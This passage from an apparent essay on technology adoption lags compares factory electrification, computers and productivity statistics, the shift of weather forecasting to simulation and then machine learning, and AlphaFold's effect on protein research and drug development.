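- After 1915 new mills overwhelmingly chose electricity. Of the 136 that opened after 1919, only nineteen did without it. Three of those had bought an old factory, and five were in towns with no other electrified mill.
- More productive mills did not electrify any sooner than less productive ones.

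The best mills were not the first to switch to electricity, which is evidence against habit or poor management as the main obstacle. Access to money may have mattered too, though the evidence is weaker. In 1915, factories owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those owned by one person, but the gap shrank to about 3 points when Damron compared factories in the same industry with similar amounts of capital.

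### The other causes of the 1920s surge

A 10% gain in a cotton mill is far smaller than the 72% rise in output per hour across American manufacturing between 1919 and 1929. According to Damron, studies including David's attribute between a quarter and a half of manufacturing's productivity growth in those years to electrification, which leaves at least half for other causes.

David's later work with Wright adds to his original account and amends it. Relative to other prices, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. War had interrupted mass immigration from Europe, and laws passed in the early 1920s ended it. Employers who had to pay more hired more selectively, kept workers longer and had more reason to avoid wasting workers' time. Henry Ford's assembly-line methods were spreading in the same years, partly because Ford was open about how they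 worked.

The surge was nevertheless broad, with productivity growth speeding up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David and Wright take this as a sign of a common cause. They liken the surge to what the economist Arnold Harberger called yeast-like growth, which raises everything at once, rather than mushroom-like growth, which pops up in odd places. Output per unit of capital also rose most in the industries that electrified most.

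Other countries had similar surges, at times that match when they gained access to electric power. Britain created a national electricity board only in 1926 and built most of its grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan imported the technology, and by 1930 its factories were more electrified than those in the United States, partly because many small workshops went straight from hand tools to electric motors. Productivity growth in Japanese manufacturing roughly doubled in the 1920s, to 4.3% a year, and then fell back. Countries that start late can copy tested designs, so the American lag probably overstates how long electrification had to take.

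### Computers and the productivity statistics

Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. That was still true almost a decade later. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports, using official figures available at the time, that output per hour in American business grew by 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996, compared with about 1.3% from 1972 to 1988 and about 3.1% from 1950 to 1972.

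Computers were too small a part of the economy to make much difference, as steam engines had been in 1800. Daniel Sichel estimated that in 1987–1993 computer hardware earned about 0.9% of GDP and software about 0.7%. The stock of hardware was growing by about 17% a year and that of software by about 15%, so their contribution to yearly growth was

0.9 × 0.17 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.26 percentage points

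David accepts that this may explain why computers added little, but says it does not explain why total factor productivity growth fell from about 1.4% a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989.

Productivity growth then recovered. Official statisticians have since revised the older figures upwards, and in the revised series output per hour grew by roughly 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 and roughly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. Stephen Oliner and Sichel, in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), attributed about two-thirds of the improvement between the two halves of the 1990s to information technology. Their estimate includes both the benefits of using computers and productivity gains in making them, which didn't depend on offices reorganising.

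The best-known evidence on firms that used computers comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt's *Computing Productivity* (2003), which followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, firms that bought more computers gained about as much extra output as the computers cost. Over five to seven years, the gains were up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt infer that firms spent those years making complementary investments. In a 2002 paper with Timothy Bresnahan, they found that firms with more computers tended to have more skilled staff and to let employees make more of their own decisions.

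These studies are better evidence for a lag than the national figures, because they compare firms that could all buy the same computers. But firms that invest heavily in computers may also have other strengths, which could affect the results over seven years. The period studied also ends in 1994, just before the national recovery began.

Better technology explains some of that recovery. Early business computers filled air-conditioned rooms and needed specialist staff. Computers reached ordinary desks in the 1980s, but many could not exchange orders or stock records with a supplier's machine. Cheap networks, and business software that used them, spread widely only in the 1990s. Dale Jorgenson, in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy* (2001), also stressed that the price of computer chips began to fall faster around 1995. The delay was therefore over forty years measured from the first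 business computers, fourteen from IBM's personal computer of 1981, and almost zero from the commercial internet. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's five to seven years is a more useful estimate of how long firms needed once they had bought the machines.

The faster growth ended after about 2004, as the figures behind the productivity J-curve show. In a 2015 paper, John Fernald found that the slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. This suggests that the large gain firms had made from networks and the related reorganisation was temporary and had ended.

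The surge in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s was also brief at its peak. Total factor productivity growth fell from 5.3% a year in 1919–1929 to slightly under 2% in 1929–1937, though the Depression makes those later years hard to interpret. David and Wright see the 1920s as the start of an era of high growth that continued into the 1970s, which is longer than any that computers have produced. David's comparison was more useful for predicting whether growth would recover than for predicting how long the recovery would last.

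David himself cautioned in 2000 that changes of this size typically take decades and that nothing guarantees a good result. He used the term "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, for enthusiasts' tendency to see the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead.

### Which causes apply to AI

The largest obstacle for many factories was getting cheap power. Firms that want to use AI face a smaller obstacle because they already have computers and internet connections. They don't have to wait for a transmission line to reach their town, although a shortage of chips or electricity could still delay them.

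AI needs no new building, but firms have software, contracts and job descriptions designed for their present way of working. These should slow adoption less than old equipment did, because replacing them probably takes less time than replacing a cotton mill. The pattern among new mills should still hold to some extent, with firms founded today organising themselves around AI sooner than firms that have to replace existing systems first.

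The need to reorganise work is the lesson that applies most directly to AI. A bank that uses AI to summarise loan applications, but still sends each summary through the same four departments, is like a mill that installed an electric motor to turn the old shaft. The bank may save a few minutes of work on each application without approving loans any faster.

Reorganization could matter less for AI than it did for electric motors. Motors saved fuel, a tiny part of a factory's costs, so nearly all the benefit had to come from rearranging the factory. AI can save paid working time, a far larger cost in most offices. A firm could therefore find AI worthwhile before redesigning anything, and the first gains could come sooner than they did with electricity.

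Access to data is partly like access to the electricity grid, because AI often can't do much for a firm until it can reach the firm's records. But a utility could connect hundreds of factories with one network, while each hospital or insurer has to sort out its own records, permissions and privacy rules. Software companies can sell tools that help, as they did with business computers, but part of the work is different in every organisation.

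Responsibility for errors has no good parallel in the history of the motor. When a motor failed, the machine visibly stopped. An AI system can produce a wrong dosage or a false legal citation that looks exactly like a correct one, so somebody has to check the work and answer for it. If AI saves an hour of drafting but a lawyer needs 45 minutes to check the draft, the firm saves 15 minutes. Part of this obstacle is a lag, because courts, insurers and managers have to agree on who is liable. The rest is a capability threshold, because a more reliable system would need less checking.

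## Weather forecasting, taken over by computers and then by machine learning

Mistakes are easier to find in a weather forecast than in a legal draft, because anyone can compare the forecast with the actual weather within days. Forecasting is also an unusual example of redomaining, because it has changed domain twice. Computer simulation began to replace human judgement in the 1950s. Machine learning began to replace simulation in the 2020s, and this second change was much quicker.

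### A forecast by hand

Before computers, forecasters drew weather maps and used experience to predict how the patterns would change. Britain's Meteorological Office also kept an index of old maps, so forecasters could find a similar day and see what had followed. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist who joined the office in 1913, distrusted this method because no weather map recurs exactly. He wanted to calculate the weather from the laws of physics. The Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes had already listed seven equations for seven unknowns: pressure, temperature, density, humidity and the wind in three directions.

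Richardson's method was to record these quantities at points on a grid, use the equations to work out how fast each was changing, move them all forward by a short time step, and repeat. As a trial, he calculated six hours of change at two points in central Europe, which took him "the best part of six weeks" (Richardson 1922, *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*). He predicted that the pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals, about a seventh of normal sea-level pressure, but the actual pressure had hardly changed.

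Richardson's method was better than this result suggests. *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (Lynch, 2007) describes repeating the calculation on a computer and getting almost exactly Richardson's figure. Small mismatches between the measured winds and pressures had set off fast waves, which swamped the slow changes that make the weather. Smoothing the mismatches out of the starting data reduced the calculated pressure change to less than one hectopascal.

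Speed was also a problem. Richardson imagined a "forecast factory" of people doing the arithmetic by hand. He estimated that it would need 64,000 people, which was too low according to Google Arts & Culture's *Lewis Fry Richardson FRS*.

### Faster than the weather, better than the forecaster

A calculated forecast has to meet two conditions before it can replace a human one:

time to collect observations + time to calculate < time until the weather arrives

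error of the calculated forecast < error of the forecaster's own

Computers met the first condition within a few years. In March 1950 five meteorologists ran a much simplified version of the problem on ENIAC, an early electronic computer at a US Army laboratory. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single layer and followed only its horizontal swirling motion. Jule Charney, who led the group, had simplified the equations so that the fast waves that had spoiled Richardson's forecast could not occur. The work took 33 days and nights and about 100,000 punched cards (Lynch, 2008, *The ENIAC Forecasts*). It produced four 24-hour forecasts, each taking about 24 hours to compute.

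| Forecast | Weather covered | Time to calculate | Hours of weather per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson, by hand | 6 hours, at two points | almost six weeks | 0.006 |
| ENIAC, 1950 | 24 hours | about 24 hours | 1 |
| Princeton computer, 1952 | 24 hours | about 5 minutes | about 290 |
| IBM 701, mid-1950s | 24 hours, on a larger map | 45–60 minutes | 24–32 |

When Lynch scored reconstructions of the four ENIAC forecasts, only one clearly had a smaller average error than a forecast of no change. But three of the four clearly beat the forecast of no change on the S1 score, which American forecasters already used to grade their own maps. S1 measures errors in the pressure differences between places, which drive the wind.

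SMHI, Sweden's weather service, dates the first operational computer forecast to 1954, on the Swedish-built computer BESK. The United States began twice-daily forecasts in the summer of 1955, using a model that divided the atmosphere into three levels. Forecasters could not use the results, according to *Our History* by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The forecasts did not become useful until 1958, when the American unit went back to a single level and improved the calculation. Dating the threshold from the start of routine US forecasts would therefore place it three years too early.

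Official American S1 scores, collected by Hirano, in *The Limited-Area Fine-Mesh Model 36-Hour S1 Score Record*, show what happened next:

| Year | Surface pressure | Upper air, about 5.5 km up |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 65.3 | – |
| 1958 | 64.9 | 50.0 |
| 1959 | 64.2 | 45.2 |
| 1969 | 51.6 | 40.6 |
| 1979 | 50.7 | 31.4 |
| 1993 | 34.4 | 20.9 |

The figures up to 1969 are for maps that forecasters drew, increasingly guided by computer forecasts. The last two rows are for computer forecasts alone. Upper-air maps improved within a year of the useful model, but surface maps did not improve until the 1960s. The one-level model described the air about five kilometres up and could not predict the formation of a storm, so forecasters had to infer the surface weather from it.

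Between 1966 and 1975, forecasters' surface maps scored about 15 to 18% better than the average for 1947–1966, while the computer's maps scored 8 to 10% better. The comparison somewhat favours the forecasters, because they were forecasting 30 hours ahead and the computer 36. In 1978, the computer's maps beat the forecasters' best recorded year for the first time. The computer was therefore good enough to help a forecaster about twenty years before it could clearly do better alone.

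### A day per decade

Since then the useful range of forecasts has grown by about one day every ten years. In the United States, 72-hour forecasts took fifteen years to become as good as 36-hour forecasts had been. By 2022 a five-day forecast was as good as a one-day forecast in 1982, according to ThatsMaths' *A Prescient Vision of Modern Weather Forecasting* (2022).

Frederick Shuman, who worked at the US National Meteorological Center, thought that computing power set the pace. Shuman (1979), in *Weather Prediction*, gives the arithmetic for the one-level model. A time step has to be shorter than the time the fastest wave takes to cross from one grid point to the next. With points 150 km apart and waves moving at up to 240 metres a second, that allows steps of about ten minutes, or 144 a day. The map had about 4,000 points, and each needed about 100 instructions per step:

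4,000 × 144 × 100 ≈ 58 million instructions

The IBM 701 could carry out about 20,000 operations a second, so the forecast took most of an hour. Halving the distance between grid points would require four times as many points and twice as many time steps, or eight times the work, even without adding atmospheric levels. By 1979 American forecasters had computers about 600 times faster, but forecasts still took about as long because the extra power had gone into finer grids, more levels and more complete equations.

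By 2006 the main computer at the intergovernmental European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was about ten billion times as fast as ENIAC. If forecasts gained about five days of range over that half-century, each extra day came with roughly a hundredfold increase in computing power. This calculation attributes the whole gain to faster computers, which were responsible for only part of it.

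Richardson's forecast would have been just as wrong on a modern computer, because his starting data were faulty. Observations of the upper air were scarce for decades. American weather services began sending up instruments on box kites in 1894, but from no more than six stations and only to about 1.5 km (Shuman 1977, *Numerical Weather Prediction*). Regular measurements in all weather began only around the Second World War, with balloons that radioed back their readings. Satellites later supplied much of the missing data.

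Difficulty in modelling the physics also held forecasts back. Errors in American wind forecasts halved in the first twenty years of computer forecasting, but forecasts of how much rain would fall hardly improved between the early 1960s and 1977. Rain often depends on rising columns of air much smaller than the spacing between a model's grid points, so models have to estimate their effect indirectly. The three-level model of 1955 had also shown that a more detailed model could do worse than a crude one. Bonner (1989), in *Recent Progress and Future Plans for Numerical Weather Prediction*, credits observations, research and computers together, which seems the fairer account.

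The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is useless, however powerful the computer. Since the early 1990s, forecasting centres have dealt with this by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If 40 out of 50 forecasts show a storm, the forecaster can put the chance of one at about 80%.

### Learning from the archive

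The second change began with models that contain none of Richardson's equations. The best known are Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast and GenCast, which appeared between 2022 and 2024. Most such models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather. ECMWF made it by combining decades of observations with a physical model that fills the gaps between them.

During training, a model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state a few hours later. The training program compares the prediction with the archive and adjusts the model to reduce the error, repeating this across about forty years of weather. To make a forecast, the model predicts the next state, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the one after it. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps takes forty rounds. Richardson had rejected the old index of maps because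 it assumed that "what the atmosphere did then, it will do again now". Machine learning also relies on the past, but it extracts general patterns from the archive rather than finding a matching day.

GraphCast's developers reported in 2023 that it beat ECMWF's best single physical forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip. GenCast's developers reported that its ensemble forecasts beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures. The developers chose those measures, but *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025), written by ECMWF's own scientists, also says that several machine-learning models match or exceed physical ones at single forecasts.

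ECMWF built its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and ran it four times a day as a public test from October 2023. It became part of the regular service on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed leading physical models by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. In July 2025 the centre added an ensemble of 51 forecasts. The first version had a fault in its rain forecasts, which ECMWF corrected in August, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

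NOAA also uses AI models in its operational forecasting. One of them makes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing the physical model needs, according to Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. These savings don't include the energy used in training. NOAA says its AI systems may extend the range of forecasts by as much as 18 to 24 hours, which would be eight to ten years of progress at the old rate of a day per decade.

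### What machine learning has not taken over

By late 2026 machine learning had taken over only part of the work, and weather centres were still running and improving their physical models. In May 2026 ECMWF improved its physical model's treatment of heavy showers and extended its AI system to forecast waves and snow cover (Qubit, *Jelentősen javul a középtávú időjárás-előrejelzés néhány új fejlesztésnek köszönhetően*, 2026). Snell's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an experimental AI model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

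AI forecasts are weakest on extremes, partly because of how developers train the models. Suppose the wind at some place is equally likely to be 10 or 30 metres a second. A forecast of 30 is right half the time and wrong by 20 the other half, so its average squared error is 200, while a forecast of 20 is always wrong by 10, so its average squared error is 100. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore predict 20, a wind that won't occur, and miss the possible gale. Lang and Magnusson note that the first generation of AI models tended to produce overly smooth forecasts. Ensembles help because separate forecasts can show the gale and the calmer wind. But the archive has the fewest examples of the most violent storms, and NOAA is still working on its AI models' hurricane forecasts.

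AI forecasts also depend on physical models for both their training archive and their starting conditions. To estimate the present state of the atmosphere, ECMWF combines new observations with a recent short-range forecast, a process called data assimilation. This is now a bottleneck, because an AI model that needs only minutes for its forecast still can't begin until the starting conditions are ready.

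ECMWF is trying to remove this dependence with models that learn directly from observations. One prototype reconstructed the weather from 1981 to 2022 in a single working day, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*. It reproduced the large patterns well, but its resolution was coarse, at about 112 km, and it made hurricanes too weak and the driest regions too humid. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), published in November, describes extending this approach to real-time forecasts. For now, the centre expects ERA5 and its planned successor to remain the standard source of training data.

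### Why the second lag was short

It took 36 years to get from Richardson's book to a computer forecast that American forecasters could use. Meteorologists spent nearly all of that time waiting for better theory, balloons and computers. Once the forecasts were useful, upper-air maps improved within about a year and surface maps within roughly a decade. Machine learning went from its first competitive models in late 2022 to routine use at ECMWF in a little over two years.

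An agreed score helped because a weather centre could use it to compare the new model with the old one on thousands of past days, and then on each new day. But American forecasters also had a score in the 1950s, so this can't be the main difference between the move to computers and the later move to machine learning.

In the 1950s the American unit had to develop automatic ways to receive and plot observations and turn them into starting conditions. AI models use the systems that grew out of this work. They start from the same data as a physical model and produce the same kinds of map, so a centre can add one to its existing system. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, this means most of the components already worked with the new technology. Governments had spent decades paying for the complementary investment for other reasons, and the two-year lag doesn't include that work.

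The third reason is that only a few organisations had to decide whether to adopt machine learning, and they employed people who could judge the results. ECMWF could also run the new model beside the old one at little cost, without relying on it for the service. Smaller services are sharing the work. According to ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction*, 17 national weather services have joined a common project, and ECMWF's *Anemoi* describes shared data and software, so that none of them has to build a system from scratch.

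Even expert users can be slow to adopt a technology. The British Meteorological Office thought one-level models were not good enough and never used them, which is partly why it had no operational computer forecast until the end of 1965, seven years after the Americans had a useful one.

Lags are therefore short, at least for improving forecasts, where the data, the scoring methods and the users are already in place. The wider benefits may take longer. An airline can use a better wind forecast in its flight plans without changing how it works, because the forecast arrives in the same form as before, but a city that gets an extra day's warning of a flood gains little until it has a plan for using that day.

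## Protein structures and new medicines

Biologists, like weather forecasters, have an agreed way to score some of their predictions. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a machine-learning system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. Biologists were using its predictions within a year. New medicines take much longer to reach patients, because finding a protein's shape is only an early step in developing a medicine, and testing a medicine on people takes years.

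### Predicting a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape affects what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. The order of the amino acids is cheap to find because it follows directly from DNA. But Hill and Stein (2026) estimate in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Researchers have published about 130,000 unique structures since the 1970s, while databases hold the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins. Only 35% of human proteins had an experimental structure on record when DeepMind published its predictions for them, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*.

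A computer can't find a protein's structure by trying every possible shape. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. At 10¹³ shapes a second, checking them all would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Real proteins don't search at random, but simulating the physics of folding is also too slow for most proteins.

AlphaFold 2 instead relies heavily on evidence from evolution. Suppose the 20th and 75th amino acids touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them larger, a second mutation that makes the other smaller can keep the protein working. Across thousands of related proteins, the two positions then tend to change together, which suggests they are close. AlphaFold 2 learned to predict shapes from such patterns by training on structures that experimenters had already published.

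To test such methods fairly, biologists have run a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction) every two years since 1994. Teams receive the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have found but not yet released, so nobody can look up the answers. The main score, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains it, is

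GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of its measured position. P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. In an invented example, a prediction that places 72% of these atoms within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 90. A prediction with percentages of 10, 25, 55 and 90 scores 45.

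CASP's assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. Up to 2016, the winning team's average rarely passed 40. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* gives AlphaFold 2's median as 92.4. It also reports that on the hardest proteins, the other teams' best models scored below 60, which is enough to get the overall fold right, while AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, with most of the details correct. One assessor, who saw AlphaFold 2's predictions before knowing whose they were, thought the team had either nearly solved the problem or cheated.

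AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2 soon became an example in arguments about how suddenly AI's effects might arrive. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange on that question, Eliezer Yudkowsky said on 14 September 2021 that AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding protein structures, but the original AlphaFold was not. He argued that a system can contain most of its successor's ideas but have a much smaller share of its effects.

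The scores support his point about the threshold. The average rose by about 20 points in 2018 and about 30 in 2020. The second jump was not enormously larger, but only it brought predictions close to what experimenters could use. Even then, predictions did not replace experiments, at least for the next few years.

### What biologists did with the predictions

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and 365,000 predicted structures for free. A year later it had published more than 200 million. If predictions could replace experiments, the number of new experimental structures should have fallen.

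The pace of experimental work on protein structures hardly changed after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021. Hill and Stein counted structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, from 2017 to early 2024 and found no decline after the release. More than 60% of the structures near the end of the period came from data collected after July 2021, so researchers were not just finishing old projects. Leading journals kept publishing experimental structures at the same rate.

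One reason is that a prediction usually shows a protein in its default state, while a researcher may need to know its shape when a particular drug is attached. Predictions also contain mistakes. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. They also suggest that tenured experts may keep doing the work they are trained to do even where it has become less useful.

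Experimenters used AlphaFold mostly to make experiments easier. In the most common method, they crystallise a protein, fire X-rays at it and work out its shape from the resulting pattern. This last step is much easier with a similar structure as a starting point, and before 2021 that structure had to come from an earlier experiment. Hill and Stein's data show how far this had changed by the end of the period they cover. Among X-ray structures solved this way with a reported starting point, more than half of those without a close experimental relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those with one.

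In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) measured uptake of AlphaFold 2 by citations. Of the structures deposited in 2024, 20.5% came with papers that cited it. Uptake followed an S-shaped curve, quick at first and then levelling off, and the first eighteen months of data were enough to predict the levelling. Citations miss researchers who looked at a prediction without mentioning it, so actual use was probably wider. Still, recorded use seemed to be levelling off well short of universal adoption, even though the tool was accurate, free and available for experts to download.

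A study by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025) seems to conflict with the flat total. Google DeepMind (2025) cites it for an increase of over 40% in novel experimental structures among researchers who use AlphaFold 2. DeepMind supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab describes its assessment as independent. Both results can be correct if already productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold more readily, which Hill and Stein say another researcher found. In that case, part of the 40% comes from existing differences between users and non-users rather than from the tool.

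AlphaFold had a clearer effect on which proteins biologists study. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before 2021 with proteins that did, since a prediction adds little where the shape is already known. Excluding papers that report structures, research on the first group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the second. Sun and colleagues found a similar change among experimenters. The share of their work devoted to novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold 2's release.

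A study of fertilisation shows how this can happen. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein called Bouncer, on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the shape of Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction nobody knew. This led the team to guess that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a group that recognises Bouncer, but it took laboratory experiments to confirm it.

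The lag for basic research was therefore between one and three years. As in weather forecasting, most of the complementary investment had already been made. Researchers had an archive of structures, an agreed way to score predictions, and software that could accept a predicted structure instead of a measured one.

Drug research has changed less. Hill and Stein looked for a rise in early laboratory tests of possible drugs on proteins with newly predicted structures and found none up to 2024. Their figures are noisy and omit most of what companies test in private. The Innovation Growth Lab found that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but it calls the effect on applied work "moderate and mixed", and a clinical citation does not show that a treatment is close.

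### From a protein to an approved drug

Drug development has four main stages, and saquinavir, the first approved drug of its type against HIV, went through all of them. First, researchers identify a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. Early in the AIDS epidemic, they found that HIV needs an enzyme called protease to produce infectious particles. Second, researchers look for a molecule that attaches to the target, then improve that molecule. Protease's structure, published in 1989, showed a well-defined pocket that a drug could block. The third stage tests whether the molecule is toxic, mostly in animals, and the fourth tests it in people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved saquinavir in 1995, about six years after the structure was published. Hill and Stein stress that this was exceptionally fast, because regulators had sped up their reviews of AIDS drugs.

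OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) gives more typical figures. The median innovative drug spends 8.3 years in clinical development, and the whole process takes 12 to 15 years. OpenAI sells AI to researchers, so it has an interest in describing traditional drug development as slow, but these figures come from published studies. Trials have also become longer, from an average of 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018. The FDA's review is a small part of the total and has shrunk from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992.

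Most drugs that enter trials fail. OpenAI's overall success rate of 7.9% comes from a study of 2011–2020 by BIO, an American trade association, which also gives the rate for each step:

| Step | Main purpose | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose, in a small group | 52% |
| Phase 2 | First evidence that the drug works | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Large comparison with a placebo or existing treatment | 58% |
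| Regulatory review | Decision on approval | 91% |

AI has mainly shortened the work before the first trial. OpenAI reports that Insilico Medicine, a drug company built around AI, took 18 months to find a target and choose a molecule for a lung disease, and under 30 months to reach phase 1. Another company, Exscientia, took under 12 months to produce the first AI-designed molecule to enter human trials.

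A simple calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose discovery takes five years and trials take seven.

| | Discovery | Trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 years | 7 years | 12 years |
| Faster discovery | 1 year | 7 years | 8 years |
| Instant discovery | 0 years | 7 years | 7 years |
| Faster discovery, and trials 20% shorter | 1 year | 5.6 years | 6.6 years |

Cutting discovery time by 80% cuts the total time by only a third, because trials are a bottleneck that faster discovery doesn't shorten. Once discovery takes one year, eliminating that year would save less time than shortening trials by a fifth. According to one analysis that OpenAI cites, AI could shorten trials by more than 20% by helping to find eligible patients and improve trial design, among other things.

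Faster discovery doesn't by itself produce more drugs. Suppose companies begin trials of 100 drugs a year and eight succeed. If discovery becomes four years shorter, each of the eight arrives four years earlier, but there are still eight a year. To get sixteen, companies have to pay for trials of 200 drugs a year or choose drugs that succeed twice as often.

On the timings in this example, a company that started looking for a drug in July 2021, when DeepMind released its first large set of predictions, would begin trials in 2022 and finish them in 2029, even with the faster discovery. The lack of an approved drug based on those predictions by 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how useful they are.

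### The trial record

By late 2023, AI-focused companies and their partners had taken 75 molecules into trials, according to OpenAI. Jayatunga and colleagues collected that figure in a 2024 paper in *Drug Discovery Today* and also counted the results. Of the 24 molecules that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. Of the ten that had completed phase 2, four succeeded, which they consider close to the industry norm.

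If those phase 1 results held up and the later steps stayed at BIO's rates, about 13% of drugs would be approved instead of 7.9%. If the phase 2 rate were also 40%, the figure would be about 18%. But four successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 70%, so the second estimate is little more than a guess.

This pattern makes sense because phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which AI can learn to predict from data on large numbers of earlier molecules. In phase 2, a drug often fails because blocking its target doesn't help patients, however well the molecule is designed.

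The most informative trial so far tested rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and gradually makes it harder to breathe. Insilico used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Zuojun Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for twelve weeks, without telling patients or doctors who received which. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025.

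The trial mainly tested safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. Among patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, the amount of air they could breathe out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres (95% confidence interval 11 to 186). In the placebo group it fell by an average of 20 millilitres (95% confidence interval from a fall of 116 to a rise of 76).

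This is encouraging but far from proof. Those two groups had only 18 and 17 patients. Calculated from the published intervals, the difference between them is about 119 millilitres, give or take 130, so the true difference could be zero. It also comes from the best of three doses, which probably makes the drug look a little better than it is. Only a larger and longer trial can show whether rentosertib slows the disease.

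OpenAI says that no AI-discovered or AI-designed drug had got through phase 3 trials by mid-2025. Since then, one drug has gained a reasonable claim to be the first. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, had met its main goals in two phase 3 trials. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger had designed the molecule mostly with physics-based simulations, helped by machine learning, and its target was already well known. The claim holds if any heavy use of computers counts as AI design, but not if AI must also have chosen the target.

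Fast discovery does not guarantee success. Exscientia's molecule for obsessive-compulsive disorder took under a year to design, but its developers dropped it after phase 1.

### Whether computing can replace experiments

Cheaper research tools have fallen short of expectations before. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has fallen roughly 80-fold since 1950, even though DNA sequencing improved about a billionfold over the same decades. Researchers call this decline Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards).

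Adam Green, the founder of Markov Biosciences, argues in his essay *A Future History of Biomedical Progress* (about 2022) that biologists are using their tools in the wrong way. He says they break living things into ever smaller parts and trust that a complete map of the parts will lead to cures. He would instead train one large, general model on every kind of biological data to predict how a possible treatment would change the state of a cell or patient. Doctors could then search for the treatment with the best predicted result, even if nobody could explain why it worked.

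His main evidence comes from other uses of AI. Chess programs that learned by playing themselves overtook programs built on human chess knowledge, and general language models overtook systems based on hand-written rules. He expected the same in self-driving cars, and predicted that Waymo would lose because it relied on detailed maps and human-designed categories. That prediction now looks wrong, since by 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers without drivers in several American cities.

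AlphaFold 2 partly supports Green. It predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the protein gets there. But it was trained on structures that experimenters had spent fifty years collecting, and CASP could measure exactly how accurate its predictions were. Nobody has a comparable archive of what happens to human patients after every possible treatment.

Green sees this problem and gives it much of his essay. Researchers can't experiment freely on people, so a model has to learn mostly from mice and from cells in dishes. He describes how well such data carry over to humans with a coefficient between 0 and 1, used as an exponent:

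equivalent increase in human data = (increase in mouse data)^coefficient

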